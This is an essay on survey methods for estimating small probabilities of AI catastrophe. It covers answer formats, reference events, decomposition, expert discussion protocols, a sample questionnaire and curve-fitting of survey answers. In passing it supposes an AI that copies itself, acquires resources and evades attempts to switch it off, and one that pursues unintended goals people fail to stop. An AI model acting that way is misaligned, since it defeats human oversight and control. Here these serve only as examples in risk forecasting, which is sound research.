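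The "1 in X" form has a different problem, because X gets larger as the probability gets smaller. People who look only at X may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*. A respondent who makes this mistake could raise X to express more concern. X also has no upper limit, and to many people a million and a hundred million are both just very large numbers. Another commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that 0.1% feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal. If so, people who want to say "possible but extremely unlikely" will settle for 0.1% when answering in percentages but choose an X far above 1,000 when answering in the "1 in X" form. This would explain the direction of the graduates' shift, but it is one reader's intuition, not an experimental result.

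Psychologists have also found that people overweight rare events when they make decisions. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) traces the finding to the experiments of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes people as acting on distorted probabilities. *A quantitative approach to choose among multiple mutually exclusive decisions* (2018) gives the usual examples of buying lottery tickets and insuring against rare hazards.

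Overweighting is easy to confuse with overestimating. Suppose someone pays $20 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $10,000, which is worth $10 on average. They may know the odds but give them double weight, or they may think the odds are 1 in 500. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) points out that both have the same effect on the decision. Only overestimating would distort a survey answer, so gambling experiments are weaker evidence about surveys than they first appear.

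The same paper gives a reason why overestimating the chance of rare events can be sensible. If a record should contain n events on average, the actual count typically varies by about √n, so the relative error is 1/√n. For n = 100, that is 10%. For a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, a 100-year record has n = 0.1 and a relative error above 300%. About 99.5% of such records would contain either no disaster or one, so someone who relied on the record alone would conclude that the yearly chance was either zero or 1%. A cautious person who sees no disasters will assume the chance is somewhat above zero. For AI catastrophe there is no record at all, so almost nothing limits how far above zero a cautious person's estimate goes.

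### Errors near zero push the average up

A belief of 0.1% can be misreported downwards by a tenth of a percentage point at most, but upwards by almost a hundred points. The errors therefore don't cancel out in a mean. If 90% of respondents believe that the chance is 0.1% and say so, and the other 10% write 50%, the mean is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%

or about 5.1%, while the median is still 0.1%. Nine-tenths of the group think the event is roughly fifty times less likely than the group's mean suggests.

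Errors can inflate the mean even when no answer is extreme. Suppose everyone believes the probability is 0.1%, but half write a number ten times too high and half write one ten times too low. The answers are then 1% and 0.01%, and their mean is just over 0.5%, about five times what everyone believes.

Whether the mean of 5.1% is a mistake depends on what the people who wrote 50% meant. If they had no idea, their answers contain no information and badly inflate the mean. If they had studied the problem and thought the chance was even, a planner who weights every respondent equally should be worried, and the median would not show why. The 2023 AI Impacts answers, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, could have come from either kind of group.

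*Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* notes that the average of several forecasts is in theory miscalibrated even if each forecaster is well calibrated. The average tends to be too moderate, so it is usually too high for a rare event.

### Why practice and payment do so little

People get better at judging everyday probabilities because they find out how things turn out, but rare events provide hardly any such feedback. A forecaster who often gives a 30% chance of rain will know within a few months whether it rains on about 30% of those days.

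Forecasting tournaments often use a squared-error score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. When the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.001² = 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.01² = 0.0001, a difference of about 0.0001. If the organisers paid $1,000 minus $1,000 times the score, a person who forecast 1% when the true risk was 0.1% would earn about ten cents less than if they had forecast correctly, and hardly anyone will spend an extra hour thinking to avoid that loss.

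Small probabilities are easier to check with many forecasts than with one. Among 500 independent events, we would expect 0.5 to happen if each has a 0.1% chance, and 5 if each has a 1% chance. The chance that none happens is 61% in the first case and less than 1% in the second, so 500 resolved questions are usually enough to tell which figure is closer. They are much less useful for distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01%, because the most likely result in both cases is that none of the events happens. For a forecast of 1 in 15 million, even a million resolved questions would probably not include a single event. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, because there aren't 500 independent cases to observe.

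Incentives are even worse for forecasts of extinction, since nobody could collect a reward for having predicted it. A forecaster who cares only about money should always give it a probability of zero. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

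For its long-run questions, the institute therefore also asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would answer, and rewarded them for being close. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment with 1,500 members of the public that supports this approach. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the experiment used short-run questions. If superforecasters write 1% when they mean something much smaller, participants earn the reward by writing 1% too. Also, most of the tournament's published estimates carried no reward.

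### Whether AI researchers make the same mistake

The graduates' results raise a doubt about the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers give probabilities as percentages. In their paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, but say that expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. Grace later replied more fully in AI Impacts' FAQ, arguing that the problem is unlikely to be big.

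Grace first argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would write 5. She wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and the mean almost unchanged. This is a good answer to the rounding objection, but it doesn't address the other sources of error. The graduates' answers are also hard to reconcile with it, since their median was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million.

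She also asks whether 10% means less than 2%, and what 50% means, if 5% really means less than 1%. Many respondents gave such numbers, and it would be strange if all of them were confused attempts to express a tiny probability. It would also be strange if many people truly believed the risk was above 10% but hardly anyone believed it was around 5%.

The 2024 answers give a rough idea of how much misreporting could affect the results. Portfolio reports that 26% of them were 25% or higher. Even if every lower answer really meant zero, the mean would be at least 0.26 × 25% = 6.5%, unless some people who answered 50% meant "I don't know". Misreporting could change the median more easily. About a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, so the median belief would be at most 1% if another quarter, or about one in three of those who answered above 1%, also believed 1% or less but gave a higher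 number. That would be a lot of misreporting for people who work with probabilities, but it is possible.

Grace also notes that the effect is extreme and surprising, and that to her knowledge researchers have observed it only once. The respondents were members of the public, not AI researchers. The later round with fewer examples does little to address these concerns, because the institute went back to its earlier respondents. The result deserves caution, but the effect is so large that a much weaker version would still matter. If AI researchers' estimates shrank by a factor only a thousandth as large as the graduates', a median of 5% would become about 1 in 15,000.

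Grace adds that even if the effect were widespread, the lower answers might be no more reliable than the usual ones. She is right, and the billion-year calculation supports her in the case of extinction from all causes. The experiment is a reason to trust both of the graduates' answers less, but it doesn't justify replacing a researcher's 5% with 1 in 15 million.

Her last argument is that if comparisons with other rare events really change minds, people who think harder about the subject should come across such comparisons and lower their estimates. Yet respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who had thought about them less. This is weaker evidence than the rest of her evidence. People may think about AI risk for years because they already believe it is large, and they may never compare it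 with other rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

Newer evidence supports Grace's view that experts will use fractions of a percent when they think a risk is that small. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, on the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%. The 2050 figures cover close to 25 years, though each depends on how fast AI progresses. But they are round numbers from a familiar range, and a median of 0.08% on one question doesn't show that a 1% or 5% on another would stay the same if the format changed.

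*Assessing near term accuracy* reports that both experts and superforecasters did substantially better than educated members of the public on 38 of the tournament's short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This makes it less likely that experts fully share the graduates' confusion. The evidence is only indirect, because a person can be good at forecasting ordinary events and still have little feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

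Grace's reply therefore shows that the researchers' median is not just a rounding error, and it makes it hard to believe that everyone who gave a high answer meant a tiny probability. It does not show whether the many researchers who write 5% or 10% would give the same numbers if they had to express them as "1 in 20" or "1 in 10" beside the odds of being killed by lightning. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, the institute had not yet tried this format with experts or superforecasters.

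## Question formats and procedures for small probabilities

The easiest way to get better estimates of small probabilities is to change the format of the answer box. Reference events and practice questions add a few minutes to a survey, while group discussion can take days of each expert's time. *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) compared seven ways of estimating the chance of extinction, with effort among the criteria, and recommended combining methods. A team on a normal budget will start with the quick changes and save the time-consuming ones for the few questions that matter most.

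### The answer box

On a percentage line from 0 to 100, every probability below 1% has to fit into the first hundredth of the line. A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same space, so the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is as wide as the step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a score of this kind, where p is the probability:

IS = −log₁₀(p)

A certain event scores 0, a 1 in 1,000 chance scores 3 and a 1 in a million chance scores 6. Winning the Powerball lottery scores 8.1.

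The form can first ask respondents which band their answer falls in (1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then ask for a number within that band. This way, they don't have to learn the formula. Stan Pinsent, a reader, suggested this in a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023).

People who write 50% when they mean "I don't know" may well choose the middle of a logarithmic scale too. If the scale runs from certainty to 1 in a million, the middle is 1 in 1,000, and if it runs to 1 in a billion, the middle is about 1 in 30,000. The scale's lower end would then partly determine the answer these people give. Giving random halves of the sample different lower ends would show how much this matters. A logarithmic scale also has no zero, so people who think the event is impossible need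 a separate box.

Words can help people find their place on a probability scale. The researchers who worked with the oesophageal cancer experts later designed a line with both numbers and verbal labels, described in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*. They put the words near the numbers, not right beside them, so that the experts would not read one as a translation of the other. They also added "(almost)" to the labels at the two ends to show where very small and very large probabilities belong. This suits a doctor who has to give many ordinary probabilities, but it is less useful for tail risks because 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million would both go next to the same label.

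The "1 in X" form is the easiest to build and avoids strings of decimal zeros. Besides the problems with large values of X, it is subject to ratio bias. Denes-Raj found that people judge a 1 in 20 chance to be less likely than a 10 in 200 chance, although the two are equal. If the same bias applies when people choose their own numbers, a chance written as "1 in X" will seem smaller than an equal chance written like "5 in 100", and respondents will choose a lower X. This would raise their probability estimates, so ratio bias can't explain why the college graduates' estimates fell so far when they switched to this form.

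Designers have little evidence for choosing between these formats. Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, note that risk research has no standard measure. They compared two rating scales, a line for respondents to mark, and two numeric formats, using events with known probabilities. A survey team could run a small version of this comparison in its pilot and keep the format in which its respondents answer most accurately.

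The Forecasting Research Institute has been working on the problem since its tournament. In 2023 it planned to test whether top forecasters can compare tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by September 2024 an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and that some formats were producing more accurate answers than others. Karger did not name the better formats and warned that the result might not hold up. These early results suggest that the format affects accuracy as well as the size of the answer, but survey designers can't use them to choose a format.

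### Reference events and rankings

A list of reference events should cover the whole range of probabilities that respondents might need, in roughly even steps on a logarithmic scale. If the events bunch together at one end, respondents may take that as a hint that the answer belongs there. The list should also extend to probabilities lower than those most people believe, because some respondents choose the last event on it.

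Survey questions should state the period over which each event could occur. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put the annual risk of death in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million for terrorist attacks, 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes. The flood risk is about 1 in 320,000 over 25 years and 1 in 100,000 over an 80-year life. Only the 25-year figure can fairly be compared with the risk of a catastrophe by late 2051.

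Even familiar figures need checking. *The Improbability Scale* gives being struck by lightning a score of 5.4, or about a 1 in 250,000 chance per year. The institute's list for the graduates gave a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning over a lifetime. Together, these imply that only about one strike in a hundred is fatal, whereas the usual estimate is about one in ten. At least one of the figures must be out of date or wrong.

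Lightning may also mislead respondents because it kills people every year, even though it is very unlikely to kill any particular person. A respondent may reason that lightning deaths happen all the time and human extinction never has, and so put extinction far below 1 in 300,000, but this compares a risk to one person with a risk to everyone. One-off events such as a run of heads in coin tosses avoid this confusion, though they are less vivid.

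Ranking spares respondents from writing any number. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris suggest asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, as researchers do when they measure how bright a light seems. Seven events with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in 10 million would divide the range into eight bands, and three questions would be enough to find the band that contains a respondent's estimate. The first question compares the AI catastrophe with the 1 in 10,000 event, and each later question halves the number of bands that remain.

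The result is accurate only to a factor of ten, but many people's beliefs are no more precise than that. The 1 in 10,000 event comes first, so it may still anchor the answers. Starting some respondents at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in a million would reveal any such effect. If the team doesn't show the probabilities of the known events, the method also depends on respondents having a realistic idea of them.

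### Bets and practice questions

Economists often prefer to infer probabilities from people's choices rather than ask for numbers. They might offer someone a choice between €300 if a particular event happens and €300 with a known probability p from a random draw, then change p until the person doesn't mind which they get. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, who used this amount in an experiment on rare events, call that value of p the matching probability. The person's attitude to risk largely cancels out because it affects both bets in the same way.

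But bets on rare events give people as little reason to think hard as forecasting scores do, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of €300 is worth only three cents. They are also hard to explain. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* compared two incentive schemes with a flat fee. Participants found the scheme based on bets the hardest to understand, and neither scheme made their average answers more accurate than the flat fee did when the experimenters supplied the true probabilities.

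Bets and stated estimates may measure different things. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* reports that people who learned about risks from experience overestimated the probability of rare events when asked to state it, but acted as if those events were less likely than they were. Paying them for accurate estimates reduced this contradiction. Bets add more confusion than information for an AI catastrophe by 2051, but they make more sense for short-run questions.

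Practice looks more promising. Beard and colleagues report that a few hours of training with free tools is enough to teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, though few of those who have estimated existential risks mention doing any. A 15-minute survey is too short for such training, but it could include two or three questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and show the correct figure after each reply. This would at least give respondents a concrete example of a probability as small as 1 in 50,000.

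The practice answers then act as reference events, with the same risk of anchoring. Respondents also learn nothing about AI from how often stings kill people. Karger suggests approaching the hard questions gradually, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill a random person 50 years from now. Past data still help with that question, but respondents also have to consider how the world might change.

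### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

A different approach is to break the event into parts that are easier to judge. Suppose a team splits an AI catastrophe into five steps. AI powerful enough to overwhelm human institutions exists by 2051, organisations deploy it widely, it pursues goals that nobody intended, people fail to stop it, and at least 10% of the world's population dies. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is

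0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.1%

If each of the five steps gets a 70% chance, the total is 16.8%, more than five times the total at 50% per step. Yet few people could say why a step deserves 70% and not 50%. The number of steps matters just as much, since splitting the same story into ten steps at 70% each gives 2.8%. People tend to avoid extreme numbers such as 97%, so a survey designer can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

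Leaving out routes also makes the total too low. The five steps describe one way AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and they exclude others, such as a terrorist using AI to engineer a virus. Adding two independent routes with a 3% chance each raises the overall risk from 3.1% to 8.9%. Fault trees, which safety engineers use to trace how a system could fail, make such gaps easier to spot. As Beard and colleagues explain, the engineer starts from the failure and works backwards, marking whether each stage requires all of its causes or only one.

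The most treacherous mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. Imagine that in half of all possible futures the world handles AI badly, and each of the five steps has an 80% chance. In the other half it handles AI well, and each step has a 20% chance. Every step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 16.4%

Multiplying the five overall probabilities gives 3.1%, which is too low by a factor of five. If the first four steps have already gone wrong, the world is almost certainly one that handles AI badly, and the fifth step has a nearly 80% chance of going wrong too. Respondents therefore have to imagine themselves in that future before answering, which is hard to do five times. Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how each event changes the probability of others, because they handle these links much better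 than fault trees do. However, they require someone to supply a probability for every link.

Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome to be less likely after they see the smaller probability of each route to it, even when they also see the correct total. A team that splits an outcome into routes should therefore also ask a different random group for the overall probability, and publish both results.

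Teams can also split an event by severity. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 20% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The experts' answers imply that about 30% of such catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' imply about 11%. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the institute's plans, suspects that many forecasters picture a loss of 99% of the population when asked about extinction. That would leave about 80 million people alive, whereas the tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Asking about intermediate levels of severity would show whether he is right.

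### Conditional trees on AI risk

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe one of the most careful uses of decomposition on AI. They looked for events that would indicate whether the danger is growing, rather than multiplying a chain of steps into a total probability. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 and for earlier events that would change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

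The team turned the interviews into 75 questions precise enough for an observer to settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did happen and if it didn't. By the same rule that links arrival and catastrophe, the two extinction estimates, weighted by the chances that the event does and doesn't happen, should add up to the forecaster's overall probability of extinction.

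A separate project at the institute, which brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, shows why the probability of the event matters. One side gave a catastrophe by 2100 a 25% chance and the other 0.1%. According to Karger, the sceptics would raise their 0.1% to 1% if a body such as METR concluded by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch it off. But they gave such a finding about a 1% chance. These answers imply that they would put catastrophe at about 0.09% without the finding, so their forecast would most likely barely change by 2030.

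McCaslin and colleagues measured each question's value of information, which is how much people expect to learn from it. Nine of the 13 questions they tested scored higher than all ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, their questions were on average nine times as informative. The highest-scoring question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, still scored only 6.3% of the maximum.

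The ranking of individual questions is shaky because the study had only eight forecasters, and they had to answer very quickly. Nearly all the experts in the study were worried about AI while the superforecasters were sceptical, so the results can't show whether expertise or opinion explains their differences. Still, the method shows what would change people's minds, which a probability alone doesn't reveal. McCaslin and colleagues concede that the method is laborious and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

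### Letting experts discuss their answers

In a survey, a respondent who misreads a question stays wrong. Group procedures give others a chance to notice. The best known is the Delphi method, which goes as follows:

1. Each expert answers alone and anonymously.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons behind them.
3. The experts answer again, and the process repeats for a few rounds.

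Anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the others by reputation, but experts who can't talk to each other may misunderstand a word for several rounds. Their answers can also converge without becoming more accurate, as Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*.

Their own protocol, IDEA, allows conversation but keeps the final answer private. The letters stand for its four stages:

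1. **Investigate.** Each member of a group of about ten studies the question alone and gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The bounds come first so that the best estimate doesn't act as an anchor for them.
2. **Discuss.** Members see one another's numbers and exchange evidence, online or in person, while a facilitator makes sure that they examine their differences.
3. **Estimate.** Everyone answers again in private. Nobody has to agree with anyone.
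4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers mathematically, with equal weights or with more weight for people who have been accurate before.

Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a four-year forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community, with 150 participants and 155 questions that usually resolved within a year. Most people's scores improved after discussion, but no group answered twice without discussion, so some or all of the improvement could have come from thinking again. Participants who commented and shared more sources also had better scores, though this may be because people who know more have more to say. Participants' ranges also became narrower, but people who gave narrow ranges were not more accurate, so an expert's apparent certainty is not a reason to trust them more.

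None of this shows that discussion helps people tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%, while superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. That is very little progress from months of argument for decisions that depend on orders of magnitude, and Karger notes that the news at the time may explain part of the change.

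Group discussion takes a lot of time. The 22 people in the institute's project on AI disagreements each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on it, or 1,100 to 2,200 hours in total, and their views hardly converged. The 1,580 people in the latest AI Impacts survey spent about 15 minutes each, or around 400 hours in total. An IDEA group can work much faster than that project did, but it still needs a facilitator and at least two sittings. It is best to run the mass survey first, because measuring the spread of opinion requires a large sample, and then invite two or three small groups with very different answers to work out why they disagree.

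### When the reasoning may be wrong

Long chains of steps and confident experts can both produce extremely small numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such numbers mean less than they appear to, because any argument might contain a mistake. An argument that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion only gives its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability of the catastrophe X is

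P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

In their example, the argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The first term is then slightly less than one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times higher than the argument's own estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

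Most arguments have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Around 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. To judge a particular argument, Ord and colleagues suggest assessing its theory, model and calculations separately.

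Suppose someone argues that an AI catastrophe by 2051 is impossible because computing power will run out. There might be a 90% chance that AI progress depends on computing power in the way the argument assumes, a 90% chance that the model of future supply is adequate if so, and a 99% chance that the calculations are right. The argument would then have about an 80% chance of being sound. If catastrophe has a 1% chance when the argument fails, the overall risk is about 0.2%, even though the argument implies there is none.

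Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a mistake in an argument can make its risk estimate too high as easily as too low. But when an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher, so allowing for mistakes tends to raise the estimate. A 5% estimate could move either way. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and the true risk in that case is anywhere from zero to 20%, the total risk is between 4.5% and 6.5%.

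A second argument can help justify a very small probability if it doesn't rely on the same assumptions as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. This helps answer the worry that no argument could justify such a small number, but independent arguments about AI are rare, because most depend on the same few ideas about how fast the technology will improve.

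The risk if a safety argument is unsound is the hardest number to estimate, and it is easy to exaggerate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) considers this problem for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. A physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Because safety assessments can contain errors, the work puts an upper limit on the risk of roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, the chance that this assessment was wrong. The limit allows for disaster being certain if the assessment is wrong, but the actual risk could be lower because a flawed safety argument does not make the collider dangerous.

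Only respondents know whether their estimates already account for the chance that their reasoning is wrong, so a survey should ask them rather than use the formula to correct their answers. If someone's answer of 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction comes from one line of reasoning and doesn't account for that chance, a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction if it is would raise the answer to about 1 in 10,000. If the answer already includes those doubts, the correction would count them twice.

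### A questionnaire for data scientists

The following questionnaire takes about ten minutes. If it is sent to the 3,750 data scientists described earlier, a 12% response rate would produce about 450 answers.

Researchers can first ask experts for the probability that, by 31 December 2051, AI will have caused the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Experts should count deaths from people's deliberate use of AI as well as from systems that nobody could control, and choose "I cannot say" if they have no basis for a number. Researchers can then ask for the probability that AI will have caused human extinction by the same date. Next, they can show experts their answers in another form, ask whether those are what they meant, and let them make changes. They can also ask for the main reason for the first answer and whether that answer allows for the chance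 that the expert's reasoning is wrong. If it doesn't, they can ask what the answer would be if it did. Finally, they can ask what could happen by 2030 that would make the first answer ten times higher or lower.

The team assigns respondents at random to one of four groups. Two answer in percentages, with a note that decimals such as 0.01% are welcome, and two answer in the "1 in X" form. One group of each pair first sees six reference events in the form it will use:

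| Event | 1 in X | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| A coin landing tails | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| Two dice both landing on six | 1 in 36 | 2.8% |
| Ten heads in a row | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Six sixes in a row | 1 in 46,656 | 0.002% |
| Twenty heads in a row | About 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| A random newborn becoming US president | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% |

Data scientists can check the dice and coins for themselves, and none of the events involves a death rate. Everyone who answers in percentages should also see a short explanation of what the percentages mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely as not, and that 0% means it is certain never to happen. This should discourage people from using 50% for "don't know" and 0% for "very unlikely". But its explanation had only one line for everything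 between 0% and 50%, so this survey should add that 1% and 0.01% are very different answers.

An "I cannot say" option lets respondents decline to estimate instead of inventing a number. The team should report how many choose it and should not fill in estimates for them. If half the respondents choose it, the median describes only the half who gave estimates.

Question 2 is a consistency check. Almost any extinction by 2051 would also meet the 10% threshold, so extinction can't be more likely than meeting the threshold. Question 3 shows people who wrote 1% the same figure as 1 in 100, so they can decide whether they meant it. The team needs to keep the original answers because the revised ones come from people who have seen both forms. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, cites earlier research in which giving more weight to people whose answers obeyed the rules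 of probability made group estimates more accurate, so the check may help improve group estimates as well as find careless mistakes.

The last three questions elicit the reasons behind the numbers, since two people who both write 1 in 1,000 may have quite different reasons. Question 6 is a short version of the conditional trees interview, and its answers can also supply short-run questions for a later survey.

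With about 110 people in each group, the survey can't measure small differences between formats, but it doesn't need to. If individual answers typically lie 1.5 powers of ten from the centre of their group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is a factor of about 2.5, so an effect even a thousandth as large as the one among the graduates would be easy to see.

Before sending any invitations, the team should write down which results would count as failure. A reasonable rule is that the survey has failed to measure a stable belief if the highest and lowest of the four group medians for question 1 differ by more than a factor of ten. It has also failed if more than a fifth of respondents originally gave extinction a higher probability than the deaths of 10% of the population, or if more than a third changed an answer at least tenfold in question 3. In any of these cases,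 the team should publish the four medians side by side instead of a single estimate.

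## Combining the answers into an estimate

When a survey asks about 31 December 2051, the analyst only has to choose how to average the answers. The existing surveys asked about other years, so anyone who reuses them must first fit a curve to each person's answers and read off the value for 2051. The type of curve usually makes little difference to the group's forecast, but the type of average can make a large one. For small risks, two standard averages of the same five answers can differ by a factor of almost four.

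### Fitting a curve to one person's answers

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These answers imply only that the respondent's probability for 25 years is between 50% and 90%. To get a single value, the analyst has to assume how the probability rises between years 20 and 50.

The simplest assumption is a straight line from one answer to the next. Year 25 is five years into the 30-year stretch between the 50% and 90% answers, so its value is

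50% + (5/30) × 40% = 56.7%

A reasonable alternative is to apply the constant-chance rule within that stretch. The chance that HLMI still hasn't arrived falls from 50% in year 20 to 10% in year 50, a fifth of what it was. The value for year 25 is then

1 − 0.5 × 0.2^(5/30) = 61.8%

Both curves match all three answers, yet they disagree by five percentage points.

Grace and colleagues use a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves defined by two numbers, one for shape and one for scale. They choose the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three answers. Two numbers are enough to match two answers exactly, but usually not three. The best gamma curve for this respondent gives about 14%, 47% and 95% where they said 10%, 50% and 90%. Its value for year 25 is about 61%, between the other two.

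The choice of curve matters far more for the years before a person's first answer. For someone who gives the 2023 median answers for full automation (10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 and 90% in 100), a straight line from zero today puts the chance by year 25 at 6%, while the gamma curve puts it below 1%. The difference hardly affects an average over hundreds of people, but it makes the fitted curve useless as evidence of how small this person thinks the chance is. Respondents type numbers into boxes and never see the curves, so they can't object to them.

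### Which of the analyst's choices matter

Adamczewski reran the 2023 data with other curves and other ways of fitting them. He objects to squared differences because they treat a five-point miss at 99% like a five-point miss at 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, and the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. In odds, the curve turned 9 to 1 into about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which punishes such misses much more heavily. If p is the person's answer and q is the curve's value, the two measures are

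squared error = Σ (p − q)²

log loss = −Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

If p is 90%, the squared error for that answer approaches only 0.01 as q approaches 100%, but the log loss grows without limit. Adamczewski estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three answers. Neither change made much difference to the group's forecast, nor did using other standard families such as the Weibull distribution. He doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, though he notes that most of the original fits were acceptable. Averaging also means that a ten-point error in one curve out of a thousand moves the mean by only a hundredth of a point, so errors would matter only if they tended to be in the same direction.

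To combine the curves, Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski takes the median instead. An analyst could also average the years that people give for each probability, but a few answers of many thousands of years would dominate the mean. The median gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or years. This is Adamczewski's only reason for choosing it, and he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

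The next table shows the results of three analyses of the 2023 answers. The first two rows are from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, which puts the 50% date for all occupations at 2110 instead of the published 2116. The last row is his preferred analysis, which pools the two questions.

| Question | Curves and average | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
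| All occupations | Gamma, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled | Flexible, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The absurd-looking year 2843 results from taking the mean. If more than a fifth of respondents stay near zero, the mean can't reach 80%, however sure everyone else is. The median is high once more than half of respondents give a high probability, even if the rest stay near zero. Adamczewski found that the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it for every milestone he tested. A median curve therefore makes the group look more certain about the date than a mean curve does.

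For 2051, linear interpolation between the dates in the table gives about 52% for HLMI, 20% for all occupations and 24% for the pooled median. To get the pooled figure, Adamczewski both changed the averaging method and merged the questions.

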